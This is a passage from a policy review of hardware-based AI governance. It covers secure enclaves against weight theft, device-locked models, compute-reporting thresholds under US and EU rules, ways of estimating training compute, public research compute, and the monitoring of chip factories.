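Even a perfect module would guarantee less than the 2020 sentence suggests. It would run models but not train them, so the weights would first have to exist somewhere else, and the developer could load them into any number of modules. The guarantee would therefore cover only the copy in that module. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that enclaves could in principle protect a model from the start of training, but that protecting it in use is easier. Someone could also train an imitation on the module's answers, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem.

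The two efforts against theft share people with each other and with the earlier reports. Sella Nevo co-wrote both the RAND report and the 2026 paper, and Miles Brundage helped with the paper, according to its acknowledgements. These links show contact but don't establish where the idea came from. Part of the original purpose survives in Gekker and colleagues' suggestion that such modules could support international agreements, because a government could make verifiable promises about who has access to a model.

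#### Models tied to devices for commercial reasons

Companies that put models into cars or medical equipment have a more ordinary reason to tie a model to its hardware: they want to be paid for each device. *Tessera* (2026) shows how easily customers could avoid paying. It reports recovering all the weights of three small models from an Nvidia Jetson, a computer built into machines, by reading the memory directly, without having to break any protection. It proposes decrypting the weights only inside the AI chip, and projects that the memory would still reach 98.4 per cent of its peak speed, so the owner would hardly notice the slowdown.

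*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) also proposes licensed weights that customers cannot move between devices, and says that, to its authors' knowledge, this use of secure hardware is novel. The idea of a model that cannot be freely copied off its chip had been in print for eight years, though the licensing scheme may be new. The claim of novelty suggests that the authors reached the idea independently of the policy reports.

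The most literal version is a chip with one model built permanently into its circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes such chips from the company Taalas. They produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU. The paper presents building the model into the chip as a commercial barrier against copying. The factory still needs the weights to make the chip, so here too a copy exists outside the chip.

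*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using the flexHEG, a rule-enforcing processor attached to an AI chip, to make the chip run only particular models with protections against misuse switched on. The paper argues that a chip cannot recognise malicious use by itself, because the harm usually depends on what people do with the result. Restricting the chip to approved models avoids the need for that judgement, but does not limit how many chips run them.

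#### Why the limit on numbers disappeared

None of these authors explains why the limit on the number of copies was dropped while interest in the hardware grew. Part of the reason is probably that a developer will pay to keep thieves out but has little reason to pay for a limit on its own copies. None of Ansari's 20 mechanisms would impose such a limit.

Open release is another likely reason. RAND's 2024 report states that once a developer has published a model's weights, securing particular copies has no value. A limit on copies would also have no value, though only for models that developers publish.

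The 2018 appendix also described a simpler substitute, which Brundage and colleagues called central access licensing. Customers use a model in remote data centres, on agreed terms, and never receive the underlying code, so no new chip is needed to keep copies away from them. This does not limit the developer, but developers already wanted to work this way.

Some of the protection against attackers who might break into the data centre has moved from the chip to the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities divided into separate zones, with links that physically carry data in only one direction. According to the report, organisations could build these today with proven technology. The design limits connectivity, requires fixed software and restricts staff access, so the report recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects,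 not for general use.

### Compute accounting and the legal thresholds

The 2020 report asked one laboratory to account for a single project in great detail, and declined to recommend a general duty to report. In October 2023, the US government went further with Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to it any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note. According to Ansari, the order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the training threshold in about 12 days. An order in January 2025 revoked these requirements.

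The EU's AI Act uses a lower figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two thresholds. The Act allows officials to update its figure but has no formula for doing so automatically.

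The only evidence linking the 2020 recommendation to these laws is their similarity, and their purposes differ. Brundage and colleagues wanted figures precise enough to compare projects and expose unreported work. The laws use a figure to decide which developers have extra duties, and a rough one is usually enough for that.

#### Estimated and measured compute

A hypothetical training run shows how rough the figure can be. A developer uses 10,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, to train a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which adds about two more operations.

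| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Chips at full speed for the whole period | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips, assuming 40% useful work | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Model size and data, six operations each | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Meter on the chips, including repeated calculations | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

All four results fall between the EU and US thresholds, so the choice of method makes no legal difference here. But for a model half the size trained on the same text, the rule of thumb gives 0.9 × 10²⁵, below the EU threshold, and the meter gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, above it. Someone has to decide whether repeated calculations, failed attempts and early experiments count before we can know which figure is right, and better hardware would not settle that.

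The treatment of reused models, which troubled the 2020 authors, has since become a way around the law. Ansari lists four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- adapting an existing model with a small amount of extra training;
- transferring abilities from a large model to a smaller one;
- enlarging a model after training it below the threshold;
- spending more compute when people use the model instead of during training.

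An accurate meter would not close the last loophole if the law counted only training. It would help with the other loopholes only if the law also specified how much of the first model's compute to include.

#### Checking the figure without a new chip

Neither law came with a technical way to verify what developers report. The nearest substitute is the billing records that cloud providers already keep, which show how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as it approaches a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work among several providers, and the method doesn't cover developers who own their chips.

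Electricity meters cover those developers too, though less precisely. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. An inspector who saw a site draw that much power for months could estimate the maximum amount of computation it might have done. A climate simulation would produce much the same readings, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

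On-chip measurement has come back partly because of these laws. O'Gara and colleagues cite the 2023 order as an example of a reporting rule that hardware could support. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests starting with the number of operations used to train a model, because that is the simplest claim about training for hardware to verify. Ansari still lists metering among the mechanisms that need research, and recommends adapting the counters in existing chips where companies cooperate and using enclosed processors for checks between rival countries.

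Cost probably explains much of the delay. The 2020 report's detailed accounting would be expensive, whereas a developer can estimate a single total from figures it already has. Lawmakers probably chose thresholds for this reason, though this is an inference. Ansari argues that the US order proved governments can administer such reporting, but the order was in force for only 15 months, and nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer tried to cheat.

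### Computing time for academics

In a 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues asked governments to fund more compute for universities so that people with no financial interest could check companies' claims. They credited several earlier advocates of such funding, including Etchemendy and Li. Later public programmes that provide this compute therefore do not necessarily stem from the 2020 report.

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private-sector partners. Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would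 receive $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre for the programme (Bruch, 2026).

MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill earlier in the year to establish the resource formally, because the pilot still lacked permanent status. An agency can keep a programme going without such a law, but a later administration or Congress could then end it more easily.

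The computing is now being provided, but without the original purpose of testing what AI companies say. NSF's announcement of the operations centre mentions scientific discovery, training and American leadership, but not testing companies' claims. A researcher could still use the resource for that, within limits. One use proposed in 2020 was to repeat a company's training run to check the compute it reported. RAND's 2024 report puts the training cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $78 million, more than twice the five-year award for the operations centre. That award pays for coordination and support, while the programme's partners provide the computing. The award therefore does not measure total capacity, but it does suggest that the programme is not meant for repeating the largest runs.

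The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. A tester who depends on a developer for compute may hesitate to embarrass it, though nothing in the announcement suggests this has happened.

Specialised public bodies, rather than universities, now do some of the checking. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. This is simpler than giving universities enough chips to train a rival model, because the institute can examine the real one. But Ansari points out that it depends on companies continuing to volunteer, and testing a finished model cannot confirm how much compute went into it. Nobody involved has said that such institutes replaced the academic proposal, and the two now cover different parts of the checking.

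### Slower chip manufacture

Branwen's 2012 essay considered regulating chip factories to delay brain emulation. Governments have since regulated the same industry to control who gets advanced chips rather than to slow progress for everyone. Exports of ASML's lithography machines are already restricted, but the leading factories can still produce as much as they can sell to permitted buyers.

A proposal to verify that chip factories have shut down is closer to Branwen's essay. Ansari reports that Barnett and others have worked on using satellite images and electricity data to confirm a shutdown. They rate the monitoring of new construction as technically ready. This kind of verification would suit an international agreement to halt AI development, so the proposal revives the method for a different purpose. The resemblance does not show that Branwen's essay influenced the proposal.

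The higher price of computing for everyone, which Branwen had acknowledged, is a more likely reason than technical difficulty for why governments have not slowed chip manufacture itself. Watching a few very large factories is easier than inspecting what thousands of chips calculate. Export controls are easier for a government to defend at home because they put more of the burden on a rival.

### Weapon records and the owner override

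Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records were meant to show that a person had ordered an attack. Ansari's taxonomy of mechanisms includes no equivalent, but this is weak evidence that the idea was dropped, because the taxonomy covers the compute used to develop AI, not weapons. Arms control specialists may have continued the work without referring to AI chips.

Military uses still come up in the chip literature. O'Gara and colleagues hope that hardware mechanisms could help countries agree on acceptable uses of military AI. That hardware would mostly sit in data centres and record how a developer trained or ran a model. It could not show who gave the order to fire, or whether anyone did, because a drone can run a copy of the finished model on its own small chip. A treaty on human control of weapons would therefore still need something like the 2013 records. The most plausible reason for the change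 of subject is that policymakers became more interested in how companies develop powerful models, though neither survey discusses the earlier proposal.

The owner override, which would have let a computer's owner choose the contents of a remote attestation report, is also missing from Ansari's taxonomy. The reason is easier to infer in this case. The override was cheap and technically simple, but it would have defeated attestation once attestation was meant to check the owner.

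The worry behind the override remains. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use chip mechanisms for surveillance, and call for rules on what outsiders may learn and how they may use it. These rules resemble the regulation that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society compared with the override in 2003, but the two proposals have no other connection. Some designers would also require several governments to approve a large training run or the disabling of a chip, so that no single country could misuse the power. Ansari rates joint control over training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no agreement on what happens when a government fails to respond. Joint control would protect countries from one another without giving the machines' owners any more say.
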